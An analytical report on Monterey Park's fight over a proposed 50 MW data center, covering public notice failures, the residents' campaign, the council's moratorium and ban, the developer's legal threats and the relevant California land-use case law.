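Yang told residents in January that the council had taken the item off the agenda in December because it knew people would have concerns. But City Attorney Berger wrote in a February 4 letter that the developer had asked for the delay. Both accounts can be true, since by that evening neither the council nor the developer had much to gain from a vote.

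On December 19 the developer asked the council to postpone the project without setting a new date. The city announced this the next day in *Public Hearing Continued for Proposed Data Center Project in Monterey Park* (2025). According to Berger's letter, the developer also agreed on December 20 to prepare an EIR.

The offer met residents' main demand from December 3, but it did little to calm them. The petition had asked for an EIR because a full review "would effectively shut this project down", and it also said that no amount of mitigation would make the project acceptable. So from the start, at least some of the organizers had wanted the EIR as a way to stop the data center. Other residents may have wanted it for its own sake, but they were still waiting for the promised meetings. The developer scheduled meetings for February 28 only after the council had taken up a ban, and the City of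 Monterey Park (2026) said that the company had not told the council or city staff about them.

### Why did residents hear about it so late?

The city had published notices, but few people would have learned much from them.

The notice for the 2024 zoning change was the hardest to understand. In the *ZCA 24 02 Data Center Regulations OP Voter Enacted Public Hearing Notice* (2024), the city said the council would consider amending Chapter 21.14 of the municipal code "to amend regulations governing data processing facilities". The notice mentioned data centers only in a passage on why the change needed no environmental review. It did not mention Saturn Park, so a neighbor would have had to know that Chapter 21.14 covered Saturn Park's zoning.

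The notice about the draft study did give the address, but the city directed it to public agencies and "interested parties". The comment period also came at a bad time, running from Halloween 2024 to the Monday after Thanksgiving, with a presidential election in between. The council held its hearing on the zoning change and adopted it during those weeks, so anyone who wasn't paying attention that fall missed both the rule and the study.

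The hearing notice of October 30, 2025, was clear about the project's size and location. It gave residents less than three weeks before the original hearing date, and the city had apparently said little about the project in public over the previous year.

Many residents said the city had publicized everything else better than the data center. Cindy Alvarado, who lives in District 2, told the council in January that the city kept people informed about parties, movie nights and Santa's mailbox, but she had heard about the data center by word of mouth. Katherine Torres, president of the Monterey Park Women's Club, knew the council members socially. "I have dinner with you guys," she told them, according to LAist. "Why didn't I know?" Another speaker had found out from a TikTok video and at first thought it was a joke.

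Language was also a problem. The population is about 65 percent Asian and 27 percent Hispanic, according to census figures in the People's Tribune article. Randye, a resident of neighboring Alhambra who gave only her first name, told the reporter that the city should have provided information in a form residents could understand. None of the three neighbors she had asked knew about the project.

Ngo put some of the responsibility on residents. He said the dispute would not have come this far if a tenth of the people in the room had attended the SPARC meetings, and the audience shouted that they had not known about the meetings either. Lo and Yang blamed the developer, which had promised outreach but had not done it. Lo said the company may have hoped to get the project through quickly.

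Ngo's complaint was reasonable as far as the zoning goes, because SPARC existed to hear from the public. But its workshops were about the future of a whole business park, and residents had no particular reason to expect a data center to result. The city may have met its legal duties on notice, but it could have done far more to tell people about a 250,000-square-foot industrial building through its existing newsletters, social media accounts and events.

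### The residents' campaign

By the time Kung saw SGV Progressive Action's posts, the city had been working on the application for about two years. Soon afterward, on January 10, 2026, the group held a teach-in at Barnes Park, and more than 100 residents came. Kana Lee, who brought her two small children, said she was impressed by the turnout because the community was not very politically active.

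No Data Center Monterey Park canvassed and used yard signs, and opponents also ran a Facebook group, a Signal chat and an email list. Their petition was in English, Spanish, and traditional and simplified Chinese, while the city's notices apparently were not in all of these.

The petition encouraged residents to meet council members one at a time and to follow up if they got no answer. It also explained how their comments could matter in court. Under CEQA, a court can order an EIR if opponents use evidence in the public record to make a "fair argument" that a project may have significant effects, even if the city's consultants disagree. The organizers told residents that their signatures and testimony could help build that record. The MND therefore gave the developer little protection against a lawsuit, which may be one reason the developer offered an EIR before anyone had sued.

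Organizers approached Ngo because his district includes the site. He told the January meeting that he had met with more than 25 people at the home of two residents and promised to propose an EIR requirement. He had also held town halls in District 5 and discussed the project's pros and cons at a local Democratic club.

The campaign also won support from the Montebello Teachers Association, whose members work in schools within three miles of the site. The association passed a resolution that called for an EIR and opposed any data center near its schools without extensive health research. Sanchez, a teacher himself, read it aloud on January 21.

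Not everyone who contacted the council opposed the project. Ironworkers Local 433 had written in December that the project would bring skilled construction jobs and apprenticeships. The city's file of letters for January 21 includes one from Shen (2026, *City Council Written Communication*) asking the council to keep the data center "from ever being built". It also includes one from Vincent Chang, a lawyer and former city clerk, who wanted the council to finish the EIR and apply any new policy only to later applications. Chang warned that a moratorium aimed at one pending project could look like changing the rules partway through.

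### The moratorium of January 21

Hundreds of people came to City Hall on January 21. Opponents rallied outside first, and staff turned the lobby into an overflow room. Yang announced that she had 95 speaker cards and calculated that giving each speaker five minutes would take eight hours. Nearly 80 residents had spoken by the fifth hour.

The speakers knew some of the documents well. When one man said that people lived 500 feet from the site, the audience corrected him, saying it was 65 feet. Other claims were badly wrong. One resident estimated the data center would use one to five million gallons of water a day, at least 30 times the total in the city's study.

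Wong said at the start of the meeting that a very small number of people had made veiled and not-so-veiled threats of violence against him. Late in the meeting, a man from East Los Angeles told the council members that people would see them walking their dogs and that they should watch their backs. Lo, who walks his dog every morning, said he wanted to report the remark to the police.

The agenda item was a compromise. Ngo had asked for a 45-day moratorium and a requirement that data center developers prepare an environmental impact report (EIR). Many speakers wanted more, and one told the council that "you don't put a pause on a tapeworm". After the members gave their views, Carrie, the District 5 lawyer, objected to the EIR requirement. She said a moratorium was meant to freeze everything while the council considered a ban, so it made no sense to tell the applicant to continue with a study.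 Berger recommended deleting the requirement and said he understood from the discussion that the council wanted to consider a complete ban.

Wong then moved to adopt the moratorium with those changes and also asked staff to work on housing in Saturn Park. All five members voted yes at about 12:30 a.m. The original proposal was to study data centers more carefully, but by the end of the evening the council had given instructions to draft a ban.

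The city's accounts differ on where the first moratorium applied. In *City Council Adopts Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the City of Monterey Park described it as applying to data centers in the city. Hou later said that it had applied to Saturn Park and that the council made it citywide when extending it. The difference did not affect the only pending application.

### The members' reasons

Sanchez, who had criticized data centers before, took the firmest position and called for an indefinite moratorium. He said that one data center would lead to others across the San Gabriel Valley, that the city would be competing with it for electricity, and that he did not want his children to grow up with health problems. He also read out a text from his wife, who had planned to speak but couldn't.

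Yang's opposition was more surprising. She said that her mother and stepfather, both in their 70s, lived within a mile of the site. But she mainly complained that the developer had provided nothing since promising more information on December 3. She compared herself to a judge who had heard from only one side. Residents had given the council good information, she said, so she was "siding with no data center".

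Lo favored extending the moratorium but did not support a ban. He repeatedly said he had doubts, and he worried that California had almost no rules on data centers after the governor vetoed most of the previous year's bills. He had read about Loudoun County, Virginia, where the industry is heavily concentrated, and had tried to meet officials from there in December. If the city ever allowed a data center, he wanted it to follow some of the strictest rules anywhere.

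Ngo was openly undecided. He said the council had to be fair to businesses as well as residents and called the choice a "risk-reward equation for the city", but added that he was "actually rethinking that process through because I'm hearing the audience". Two weeks later he proposed the ballot measure.

Wong said only that he supported the moratorium and was open to further measures. He could not discuss the project, so his vote is weak evidence of what he thought of it.

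### New information, public pressure or elections?

Pugh argued in his February letter that the council had reversed itself without credible evidence, under pressure from opponents. He was right that the evidence about the building had hardly changed since November, when staff were ready to recommend it. Members mostly cited news about data centers elsewhere or objections from people living near this one. Some of what Yang called good information was wrong, as the water estimates show.

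But between November and January, the members learned how strongly residents opposed the project and saw the developer fail to hold the meetings it had promised. A council deciding whether to sign a long-term contract with a company can reasonably take both into account. The MND also had real gaps, especially on generator exhaust, and residents helped draw attention to them.

Public pressure best explains the timing. In September, the council voted 5–0 for rules that allowed data centers, and no member seems to have proposed changing them until large crowds began to appear. Ngo's position shifted each time he met residents. He promised an EIR requirement to people at a neighbor's house, later added the moratorium, and began to reconsider the whole idea after five hours of testimony. Sanchez is a partial exception because he had raised concerns earlier, though he too voted for the September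 ordinance.

The influence of elections is harder to judge. The petition warned members that a vote for the project would have "consequences at the ballot box", and the man who told them to watch their backs also said they would be "done by November". Pugh wrote that the members saw the public pressure as politically threatening. No member gave this as a reason, but few politicians would. Fear of losing office may not be a separate explanation from public pressure, since elected officials listen to crowds partly because crowds vote. A member who sincerely wanted to represent the district would have done much the same as one who only wanted to keep the seat.

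Some residents suspected that money had influenced the council's earlier support. One speaker in January told the members that everyone in the room believed they had been paid. In April a resident, Ellis Seto, said that a council member had accepted a campaign contribution from the developer, but did not give a name, an amount or a date. California candidates must list donors of $100 or more in public filings, so the claim should be checkable, but without a matching entry it is only an accusation. Ngo answered a related charge by saying that he had met Marsh just three times, at a SPARC meeting, a council meeting and a library gala. Even if Seto was right, a contribution might explain one member's earlier support for the project, but it would not explain why all five members voted for the moratorium.

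## Could the developer have won the lawsuit it threatened?

HMC StratCap probably would not have won. It had no permit or signed agreement for its data center, and California courts generally let a city change its rules until a developer has one or the other. The company's best precedent was a 1981 decision that struck down a ballot measure aimed at a single housing project, but that city, unlike Monterey Park, had already approved the project.

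No court ruled on the company's claims. Colorado Boulevard (2026) reported that HMC StratCap withdrew its application in the spring and indicated that it would not oppose the ballot measure. By early December 2026, there were no reports that it had sued.

### The letter and the reply

Pugh's letter of February 4 was three pages long and cited no court decisions. He wrote that he was preserving issues for the record. This is a normal first step, because California courts generally expect people to raise their objections with a city before they sue over its decision. He made four claims:

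- Council members were biased. Their statements to the press, their coordination with opponents and their remarks at meetings showed "an unacceptable probability of bias".
- A citywide ban would be an unconstitutional taking of the company's property, and long moratoriums with no evidence behind them could be one too.
- The council had denied the company due process, both by acting arbitrarily and by treating it unfairly along the way.
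- The council had denied the company equal protection of the law. On paper the rules would cover all data centers, but StratCap's was the only one proposed in the city, and Pugh said the council was acting out of ill will.

Berger mainly argued that the project needed a zone change and a development agreement, both of which were legislative decisions for the council. "Judicial interference with such decisions is unlikely," he wrote. He said the proposed policy concerned data centers in general, as he had already told Pugh on January 21. He answered the complaint about roadblocks and delay by citing Pugh's messages from November and December, in which the company had asked for postponements or agreed to more study.

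He also warned that the city would try to recover its legal costs, which state law allows when someone sues a public body for damages without reasonable cause or good faith. He said Pugh's threats interfered with the officials' constitutional rights and cited the state law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking on public issues.

Berger was right about the delays he listed. His warning about costs was weaker, because the 1981 precedent would probably have given the company reasonable cause for its claim, even if the claim lost. He did not answer the takings claim.

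Berger told the council on March 4 that HMC StratCap had threatened several times to sue and that "we have come up with a litigation strategy", according to CALÓ News (2026). The council had authorized him to take the company to court if it sued first, as Huang reported in *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers as it braces for possible lawsuit*.

### Did the company already have a right to build?

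A developer with a vested right can finish a project even if the city later changes the rules. In California, developers get this right late in the process. In *Avco Community Developers, Inc. v. South Coast Regional Com* (1976), Justice Mosk wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that owners acquire the right when they do substantial work and take on substantial liabilities "in good faith reliance upon a permit issued by the government".

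Avco was building a planned community in Orange County. For one 74-acre tract, it had the right zoning, an approved subdivision map and a permit for rough grading. It had spent about $2.1 million, owed another $740,000, and was installing storm drains, streets and utilities when a new coastal protection law took effect. The court held that the new law applied because Avco did not have a building permit.

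Mosk added that landowners have no vested right in existing zoning. Otherwise, he reasoned, a tract subdivided decades ago could stay exempt from every later rule.

HMC StratCap's project was much less advanced than Avco's. The company had not started work on the site, and the council had not approved any part of the project. It had spent money on land, plans and consultants, but under *Avco* that does not create a right to build. Berger said on March 4 that the project did not appear to be vested, since there was only an application on file and no hearing date.

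A few years after *Avco*, the state legislature let developers lock in the rules earlier by signing a development agreement with the city. Monterey Park had required such agreements for data centers since 2024, but the council had not signed one with HMC StratCap. If it had, a later ban would probably not have applied to Saturn Street.

### Biased council members

The law on bias depends on the kind of decision a council is making. When members set general policy, they act as legislators, and voters expect them to have opinions. When they apply existing rules to one person's application, they act more like judges and must be reasonably impartial. Lawyers call such decisions quasi-judicial or quasi-adjudicatory.

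Pugh's phrase about an unacceptable probability of bias comes from cases of the second kind. One is the California Court of Appeal's *Nasha v. City of L.A.* (2004). A company wanted to build five large houses in the hills above Los Angeles, and neighbors appealed the project's approval to a planning commission. Shortly before the hearing, commissioner Tony Lucente wrote an unsigned newsletter article that called the project a threat to a wildlife corridor. He did not disclose that he was the author, and he cast one of the three votes needed to overturn the approval. The court threw out the commission's decision and ordered a new hearing before an impartial panel.

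The law firm Perkins Coie described a similar case from 2020, in which a court set aside Sacramento's denial of a gas station permit because a council member had shown bias.

Pugh had evidence that two council members had taken sides. According to Streetsblog LA, he was referring to Sanchez and Yang, who had both spoken publicly against data centers. In January, Yang had compared herself to a judge before saying which side she was on. If the council had then denied an ordinary permit, a court might well have overturned the denial.

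But the council was considering a general rule. The court in *Nasha* explained that the fair-hearing requirement does not cover rules of general application based on broad public policy. The Supreme Court of California had already held in 1980 that even an initiative to rezone three neighboring properties was a legislative act. A citywide ban is a clearer example of a legislative act.

Pugh answered that the project combined both kinds of decision, so strict rules applied. He may have been right about parts of the application, but the council was not deciding the application on February 4. California law also treats approval of a development agreement as a legislative act. The bias claim was therefore a weak challenge to the ban.

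The claim would have caused the city more trouble if the ban had failed and the application had come back. Wong was already staying out of decisions on 1977 Saturn Street. If a court had also excluded Yang and Sanchez, only Lo and Ngo would have remained, and a five-member council needs three members to do business. Courts can let a disqualified official take part when nobody else can make the decision, so the exclusions would not necessarily have prevented a vote on the project, but any denial would have been easier to challenge.

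### Due process

Pugh argued that the company had been denied procedural due process because it had not received a fair hearing. Pugh also argued that stopping the project would violate substantive due process because the decision would be arbitrary even if the procedure was fair.

The California Court of Appeal's decision in *Las Lomas Land Co. v. City of LA* (2009) involved a closely similar dispute and is very bad for the developer. Las Lomas wanted to build 5,553 homes, offices and a hotel on 555 acres north of Los Angeles. It worked with the city's planners for almost six years and spent millions of dollars on studies. A council member, Greig Smith, allegedly misrepresented the project in public and asked city departments to stop working on it. The city's lawyers advised that Los Angeles was legally required to finish the EIR. The council ended the review anyway in March 2008, and Las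 Lomas sued for more than $100 million.

The courts dismissed the case without a trial. At that stage they had to assume that the facts Las Lomas alleged were true, so better evidence against Smith would not have saved the constitutional claims.

On procedure, the court held that the federal guarantee protects only benefits to which a person has "a legitimate claim of entitlement". An applicant has no such claim if the city is free to refuse, even if the applicant owns the land. HMC StratCap needed a development agreement that the council could refuse, so it had no such claim either.

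The substantive standard is even higher, requiring a developer to show outrageous conduct that amounts to "a true abuse of power". The court in *Las Lomas* relied on an earlier case from San Bernardino whose facts resemble Pugh's account of Monterey Park. City officials there at first supported a development, but a council member vigorously opposed it and proposed an ordinance to block it, and the council later stopped it. These facts were not enough to prove a violation.

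Pugh called Monterey Park's change of position "flip-flopping based purely on public opposition". Even if that was accurate, it would probably not have helped him. Legislators are allowed to change their minds because voters object, and they heard many objections at the January hearing.

*Las Lomas* also settles whether the council had to wait for the EIR, as the unions asked it to on February 4. The court held that CEQA does not apply to projects that a city rejects, so a city can reject a project at any point in the review. The unions could argue that waiting was wiser, but the law did not require it. The favorable draft MND, which Pugh relied on heavily, did not oblige the council to approve anything either.

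The developer's lawyers must have known about *Las Lomas*. Pugh copied a colleague at Sheppard Mullin on his letter, Rockard Delgadillo, whom the 2009 opinion lists as the city attorney of Los Angeles.

### Equal treatment

Most equal protection cases involve discrimination against a group, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that a single person can sue as a "class of one". The village had asked Grace Olech for a 33-foot easement across her land before it would connect her to the water supply, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. A person suing on this basis has to prove that the government intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so.

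Pugh saw the lack of any other proposed data center as proof that the city was targeting his client. But with no other proposal, the company could not point to a similar developer that the city had treated better, which made the first part of the test harder to meet. It could have compared itself with other businesses in Saturn Park, but none of them was asking for nearly 50 MW of power or two dozen diesel generators.

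The third part would have been harder still to prove. A court has to uphold the city's decision if it can think of any reasonable basis for it, whether or not that was the council's actual reason. The noise at night, the stored diesel and the demand on the grid would each probably have been enough. Opponents got some facts wrong, especially about water, but that would not have mattered much under this test.

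In *Las Lomas*, the court also doubted that class-of-one claims apply to large development decisions. The village in *Olech* departed from a clear 15-foot standard, but a council weighing a large project has no such standard, and its work involves treating applicants differently.

This leaves Pugh's claim of ill will. The Supreme Court did not rule on ill will in *Olech*, because the plaintiff had a good case without it. The federal appeals court that covers California has sometimes let plaintiffs argue that a city's stated reasons were a cover for a grudge, so this claim might have lasted longer in federal court than the others. But it is hard to call the members' public complaints a grudge, because they were mostly about the effects of data centers and the company's failure to hold the meetings it had promised.

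The council also made the ban look more general in March. The draft measure would have covered only data centers of one acre or more, and the council removed that limit, according to CALÓ News. Residents wanted the change to close a loophole, but it probably helped the city legally too, because a ban on large sites alone would have affected HMC StratCap and hardly anyone else.

### The Costa Mesa precedent

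The case that should have worried the city most was *Arnel Development Co. v. City of Costa Mesa* (1981), in which the Court of Appeal struck down an initiative that voters had passed to stop one apartment development.

Costa Mesa had spent more than 18 months planning for the Arnel property and held over 30 public hearings. It rezoned the land in November 1976, and in July 1977 it approved a final plan for 127 houses and 539 apartments. Neighbors then started a petition to allow only single-family houses on that property and two others next to it. Voters approved the initiative in March 1978 by 4,295 to 3,901.

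Kaufman gave two main reasons for striking down the initiative. The first was that it was arbitrary and discriminatory. The city had recently zoned the land to allow the project, and nothing important had changed since. If the council had reversed itself just to defeat the project, Kaufman wrote, a court would undoubtedly have found the rezoning invalid, and voters have no more power over zoning than the council does.

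The second reason was that the initiative served only the neighbors. Costa Mesa needed 6,000 more homes for people with low and moderate incomes, and the housing market extended well beyond the city. When a land-use rule has large effects outside a city, California courts ask whose interests it affects and whether it is a reasonable compromise among them. Kaufman found that nobody had attempted such a compromise.

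The Monterey Park dispute resembles this in several ways. The council had voted in September 2025 to keep data centers on the list of uses for Saturn Park, then backed a ban within six months. It had no new study of the project, and the only pending application was HMC StratCap's. But there are also large differences:

| | Costa Mesa, 1978 | Monterey Park, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 127 houses and 539 apartments | One data center |
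| City approvals before the measure | Rezoning, a specific plan and a final development plan | None for the project |
| Who proposed the measure | A homeowners' association | The city council |
| Land covered | Three adjoining properties, 68 acres | The whole city |
| Regional need | Affordable housing | Data center capacity |

The lack of approvals is the most important difference. Costa Mesa's council had zoned the land specifically to allow the Arnel project. Monterey Park's council had adopted a general rule that let developers apply, but kept the power to reject their applications. Wong had denied that the council wrote this rule for any particular data center. If residents had proved him wrong, they would have helped the developer by making the case look more like *Arnel*.

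Housing also gets special treatment because the state has declared the shortage of affordable homes a matter of statewide importance, and Kaufman relied on this. A data center also serves customers outside the city, and the project would have brought work to union members across the region. But companies can build data centers in many places, and Monterey Park could argue that its residents would bear most of the local burdens.

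A city can write a general rule with one target in mind, so the scope of the ban would not have settled the matter. Courts may look at ballot arguments to find a measure's purpose, as Kaufman did, and the Costa Mesa arguments named Arnel. Monterey Park therefore had a reason to talk about data centers in general, as Yang had asked the council to do on February 4.

Later courts have not read *Arnel* as a ban on singling out a property. According to the land-use lawyer Katherine Hart, the court in a case between Arcadia Development and the city of Morgan Hill accepted that an ordinance had treated the company's land differently but still ruled for the city. The court asked whether the restriction had a rational basis related to the public welfare, and it said *Arnel* was different because that case involved purely local concerns.

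HMC StratCap could have made a serious argument from *Arnel* but would probably have lost. A win would have had limited value because the 2024 rules would have applied again, and the company would still have needed a development agreement from a council that did not want to sign one.

### An unconstitutional taking

The government can take property without seizing it, by regulating it too heavily. A rule that destroys all of a property's economic value is nearly always a taking. For less severe rules, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much money the owner lost, how much the rule upset the expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took.

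Owners rarely win under this test. A 2013 Law360 article compared damages for a temporary taking to unicorns and the Loch Ness Monster.

The company's finances are the best evidence on the first factor. DigiCo, the HMC-backed trust that held the property, paid US$39 million for 1977 Saturn Street and US$33.5 million for a neighboring site, according to Real Estate Source's *DigiCo sells LA data centre sites*. DigiCo Infrastructure REIT's *DigiCo Withdraws LAX1 Development Application* (April 2026) gave the two sites a combined book value of US$71 million. The trust later agreed to sell both for about what it had paid, though the sale was still subject to conditions.

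The company therefore lost about two years, the money it had spent on planning and the profit it had hoped to make, but little of the money it had put into the land. Courts have allowed restrictions that caused far bigger losses. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking near homes, although the brickyard's owner said it cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000.

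HMC StratCap could also have used the site for something else. The site had an office building, and the September 2025 rules allowed several other uses in Saturn Park. Demand for offices was weak, but the constitution does not guarantee an owner the most profitable use.

Pugh's claim about moratoriums was no stronger. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), moratoriums had kept landowners around Lake Tahoe from building for 32 months. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as an automatic taking and said courts should weigh the *Penn Central* factors. It did suggest that moratoriums of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Monterey Park's moratorium began in January 2026, and in March the council extended it to January 2027, making it about a year long.

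A narrower challenge to the moratorium might have had a better chance. California cities can adopt an urgent moratorium only if they find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. ELR's *Hoffman St., LLC v. West Hollywood, City of* (2009) summarizes a case in which a court struck down a moratorium's extension because the city had not made the findings the law required. But that case involved apartment buildings, for which the state requires extra findings. Monterey Park could also have fixed a missing finding by voting again.

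### The claimed assurances

On March 4, Marsh told the council that the city had given "assurances about the viability of data center development" before the company bought the site in December 2024. If true, this would matter most for the second *Penn Central* factor, the owner's expectations.

The best precedent for the company is *Lockaway Storage v. County of Alameda* (2013), a California Court of Appeal decision. Lockaway bought land in Alameda County after the county confirmed that it could rely on a 1999 permit to build a storage facility. Voters then passed a measure that restricted such facilities. The county encouraged Lockaway to keep going for 18 months after the measure took effect, then said the measure had barred the project all along. The courts ordered the county to pay about $829,000 for lost profits and higher construction costs, plus interest and legal fees.

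Marsh's account sounds similar to Lockaway's, with a purchase, assurances, a ballot measure and a change of position. But Lockaway's assurance was about a permit the county had already issued, which is partly why Perkins Coie's *County Can't Use Growth Control Initiative to Bar Previously-Approved Project* (2013) described the circumstances as unusual. HMC StratCap had no permit, and the city started considering a ban before approving anything.

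It is unclear what the city told the company, because in the remarks that Huang quoted, Marsh did not say who gave the assurances or what was promised. The city had sent encouraging signals. It published a favorable environmental study in October 2024 and named data centers as a permitted use in Saturn Park that November, just before the purchase. An official could honestly have called the project viable at that point. But the company could also see from the November rule that it would need the council's agreement.

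There are three other reasons for doubt. In his February 4 letter, Pugh did not mention any assurances made before the purchase, although they would have supported his takings claim. Marsh had told the council in 2024 that the company hoped to close the purchase by August 30, so it was ready to buy months before the new rule. And the company would have owed another US$10 million if the development won approval, according to Real Estate Source. Buyers and sellers agree on payments like this when they know approval is uncertain.

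Even a clear promise from an official would probably not have given the developer a right to build. In *Avco*, Mosk relied on *Anderson v. City Council* (1964), in which owners said they had bought land because city officials assured them they could build a service station. The city later changed the zoning, and the owners lost because they had no building permit. Mosk also held that a government cannot contract away its power to regulate land in the future.

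Las Lomas, the company that sued Los Angeles, argued that it had relied on the city's practices and statements. The court called this "a mere expectancy". A developer can sometimes sue over a broken promise, but the promise has to be clear, and courts will not enforce it if doing so would defeat a policy that protects the public. A statement that a data center was viable is much weaker than a promise to approve one.

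The assurances could still have mattered in negotiations. Any company emails showing that officials had encouraged the purchase would have embarrassed the city and made a court more sympathetic to the takings claim. Without such documents, the claim of assurances added little to the public record the city had already created.

### What the threat could achieve

A weak lawsuit can still be expensive to defend. Pugh also wrote that public records, discovery and depositions would expose the city's unlawful acts. This was probably his most effective threat, because Ngo had met with opponents in a private home, and few politicians would want to answer questions about that under oath. Pugh also said repeatedly that his client would rather work with the city than sue.

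If the threat was meant to make the council drop the ban, it failed. The council voted unanimously to pursue the ban that night and again in March. By then Marsh was talking about "alternative land uses" for the property, which suggests the company was already looking for alternatives to fighting the ban.

Most of the company's options have since expired or become less useful. California usually gives people 90 days to challenge a new zoning rule, and the deadline for challenging the ban the council passed in May was in August. The company could still, in theory, file a federal civil rights claim, which has a two-year limit. But it would have to explain what it lost on land it has agreed to sell for about what it paid.

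Other developers across the country are now making similar arguments in federal lawsuits, claiming that new moratoriums target them and violate due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. *Locals are challenging a million-square-foot data center* (Brennan, 2026) reports that a developer in Imperial County, California, said in June 2026 that he was suing over a 45-day moratorium. In April, the county had approved a plan to combine the land for his project, so he at least had an official decision to cite. He argued that the county had not shown a true emergency, which is a narrower claim than most of Pugh's and probably a better one.

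## Why ask the voters when the council could pass a ban itself?

The council passed a ban itself on April 20, six weeks before the election. But any three of its five members could have repealed that ban at a later meeting. The council wanted the ban in the city's land-use plan, which only voters can change.

On March 4 the council voted unanimously to extend the moratorium, put Measure NDC on the June ballot, and have staff draft a ban that could take effect before the election. City attorney Berger wanted all three. "I like the belt, suspenders and girdle approach to most things," he said, according to *Monterey Park moves to ban data centers* (Huang, 2026). Residents had written letters the day before asking for a "belt and suspenders" approach.

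| | Moratorium | Council ordinances | Measure NDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government Code section 65858 | The council's ordinary zoning power | Elections Code sections 9222 and 9217 |
| Who adopts it | Council, with four of five votes | Council, with three of five votes (four for immediate effect) | Voters, by a simple majority |
| Start | January 21, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | Ten days after the council certifies the result |
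| End | January 21, 2027, with one more year possible | No end date | No end date |
| Who can undo it | Council | Any later council | Voters |

### The moratorium

Section 65858 lets a city halt a type of development for 45 days while it studies new rules. After a public hearing, the council can extend the halt by ten months and 15 days, and later by one more year, for a total of two years. The city announced the hearing in February (City of Monterey Park, 2026), and the council first extended the halt on March 4, three days before it was due to expire.

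A moratorium is a poor substitute for a ban. Monterey Park's must end by January 2028, and it is legally meant to be in place while the city works on permanent rules. One of the residents' letters warned that a moratorium "signals to developers that applications will eventually be processed". Hou, the community development director, told the council in April that relying on the moratorium could leave people unsure whether data centers were still allowed in some parts of the city.

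The moratorium was also legally weak because it stopped staff from accepting new applications or processing pending ones. A California appeals court held in 1999 that section 65858 lets a city stop approving projects but not stop processing applications. A lawsuit on this point would not have won HMC StratCap a data center, because the council could have finished reviewing the application and then refused it. But the suit would still have made the moratorium less useful as the city's only protection.

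### Why only voters could change the plan

The ban that went to voters amends the land-use element, the part of the general plan that sets out what kinds of development belong where. Voters approved the current version in November 2020 as Measure JJ. Under Elections Code section 9217, a council cannot repeal or amend an ordinance voters adopted unless the ordinance allows it.

Measure JJ allowed the council to write zoning rules to match the land-use element, and the council cited that clause when it changed the rules for data centers in November 2024. But the council could not change the land-use element itself.

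Changes to Monterey Park's land-use element already needed voter approval before Measure JJ. The City of Monterey Park's *City Attorney's Impartial Analysis Measure II*, written for an earlier proposal to replace the element, explained this requirement and said that voters had last considered the element in 2001. It also compared the general plan, and the land-use element in particular, to a constitution. Berger likewise called the element the city's "land-use constitution" on March 4, according to CALÓ News.

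Zoning must agree with the city's general plan, and courts can strike down zoning that doesn't. With the ban in the plan, a future council cannot bring data centers back by rezoning a business park.

Berger went further and told the council that the element had to change to make sure the ban took effect citywide. That is hard to reconcile with the council's decision in April to remove data centers from the zoning rules without an election, the same way it had added them.

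A narrower version of his argument is more convincing. The City of Monterey Park calls Saturn Park an "Innovation/Technology Zone". A developer could have argued that a ban on data centers there conflicted with the plan voters had approved. Changing the plan itself removed that objection.

The vote was mostly about making the ban last. Dave Jones, a longtime District 5 resident, reminded the audience on April 20 that the council had once voted to allow data centers. "They could just as easily vote for them again in the future," he said.

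Because voters approved the ban, only another citywide vote can overturn it, according to The Real Deal's *Monterey Park voters reject data center development* (2026). But three council members can call that vote at any time, without a petition. The state legislature could also pass a law that overrides local bans.

### How a council puts its own measure on the ballot

Residents who want a citywide vote normally have to collect signatures. Section 9222 of the Elections Code lets a council submit an ordinance to voters by resolution, without signatures, as long as the election is at least 88 days away. For an election on June 2, the deadline was March 6.

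A petition could not have met that deadline. Between February 4 and March 6, residents would have had to get an official title and summary, collect signatures from 10 percent of the city's registered voters, and wait for officials to check them. The council's route was faster, but according to City Council Transcripts, the council set aside $210,000 of public money for the election and another $100,000 for the lawsuit it expected.

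The council's decision to write its own measure also raised the question of whether the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) applied, since CEQA can cover a measure that a council chooses to put on the ballot. When residents qualify an initiative, the city must put it to a vote if the council does not adopt it, so there is no decision for an environmental study to inform.

The California Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Friends of Sierra Madre v. City of Sierra Madre* (2001). The city council had not done an environmental study before asking voters to remove 29 properties from a list of historic landmarks. Voters agreed, but the court threw out the result.

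Monterey Park's lawyers clearly had this case in mind. In the City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026* (2026) and the resolution that accompanied it, the council cited the case by name and gave four reasons for not doing a new study:

- The ban would not cause any physical change, because it only meant that nobody could build data centers.
- For the same reason, it could not have a significant effect on the environment.
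- It was not a "project" as CEQA defines the word.
- The city had already prepared an EIR for the land-use element, and the ban would have no effects beyond those in that study.

The third reason is the weakest, because the court in *Friends of Sierra Madre* treated a council's ballot measure as a project. The city's paperwork also shows some confusion on this point. Staff had to describe the measure on a form for projects, the City of Monterey Park's *Notice of Determination* (2026), and they added the note "THIS PROJECT DOES NOT CONSTITUTE A PROJECT".

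The first two reasons are much stronger. Monterey Park had no large data center, and a ban would keep it that way. The developer might build elsewhere and pollute another neighborhood. The state supreme court accepted in 2007 that limits on building in one place can push it to another, but nobody could predict where a single 50 MW data center would go or whether it would do more harm there.

Filing the notice also helped the city, because opponents then generally have only 30 days to sue under CEQA. The city filed it on March 10, so that period ended on April 9, almost eight weeks before the election.

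### The drafting, February 4 to March 6

By March 4, staff had dropped the housing proposal from the draft, as many residents had asked. CEQA was another good reason to drop it, though city officials do not seem to have said so. A measure that allowed new apartment buildings would have led to construction, so the council could not have claimed that the measure would cause no physical change. If the EIR for the land-use element did not cover the extra homes, the city would have needed a new study, which it could not have finished by March 6.

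Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* (2026) includes an early description of the March 4 draft, which differed from the measure that voters approved. The draft counted a facility as a data center only if it was on "one or more acres of land". It exempted data processing facilities on less than an acre if they were incidental to another use of the property.

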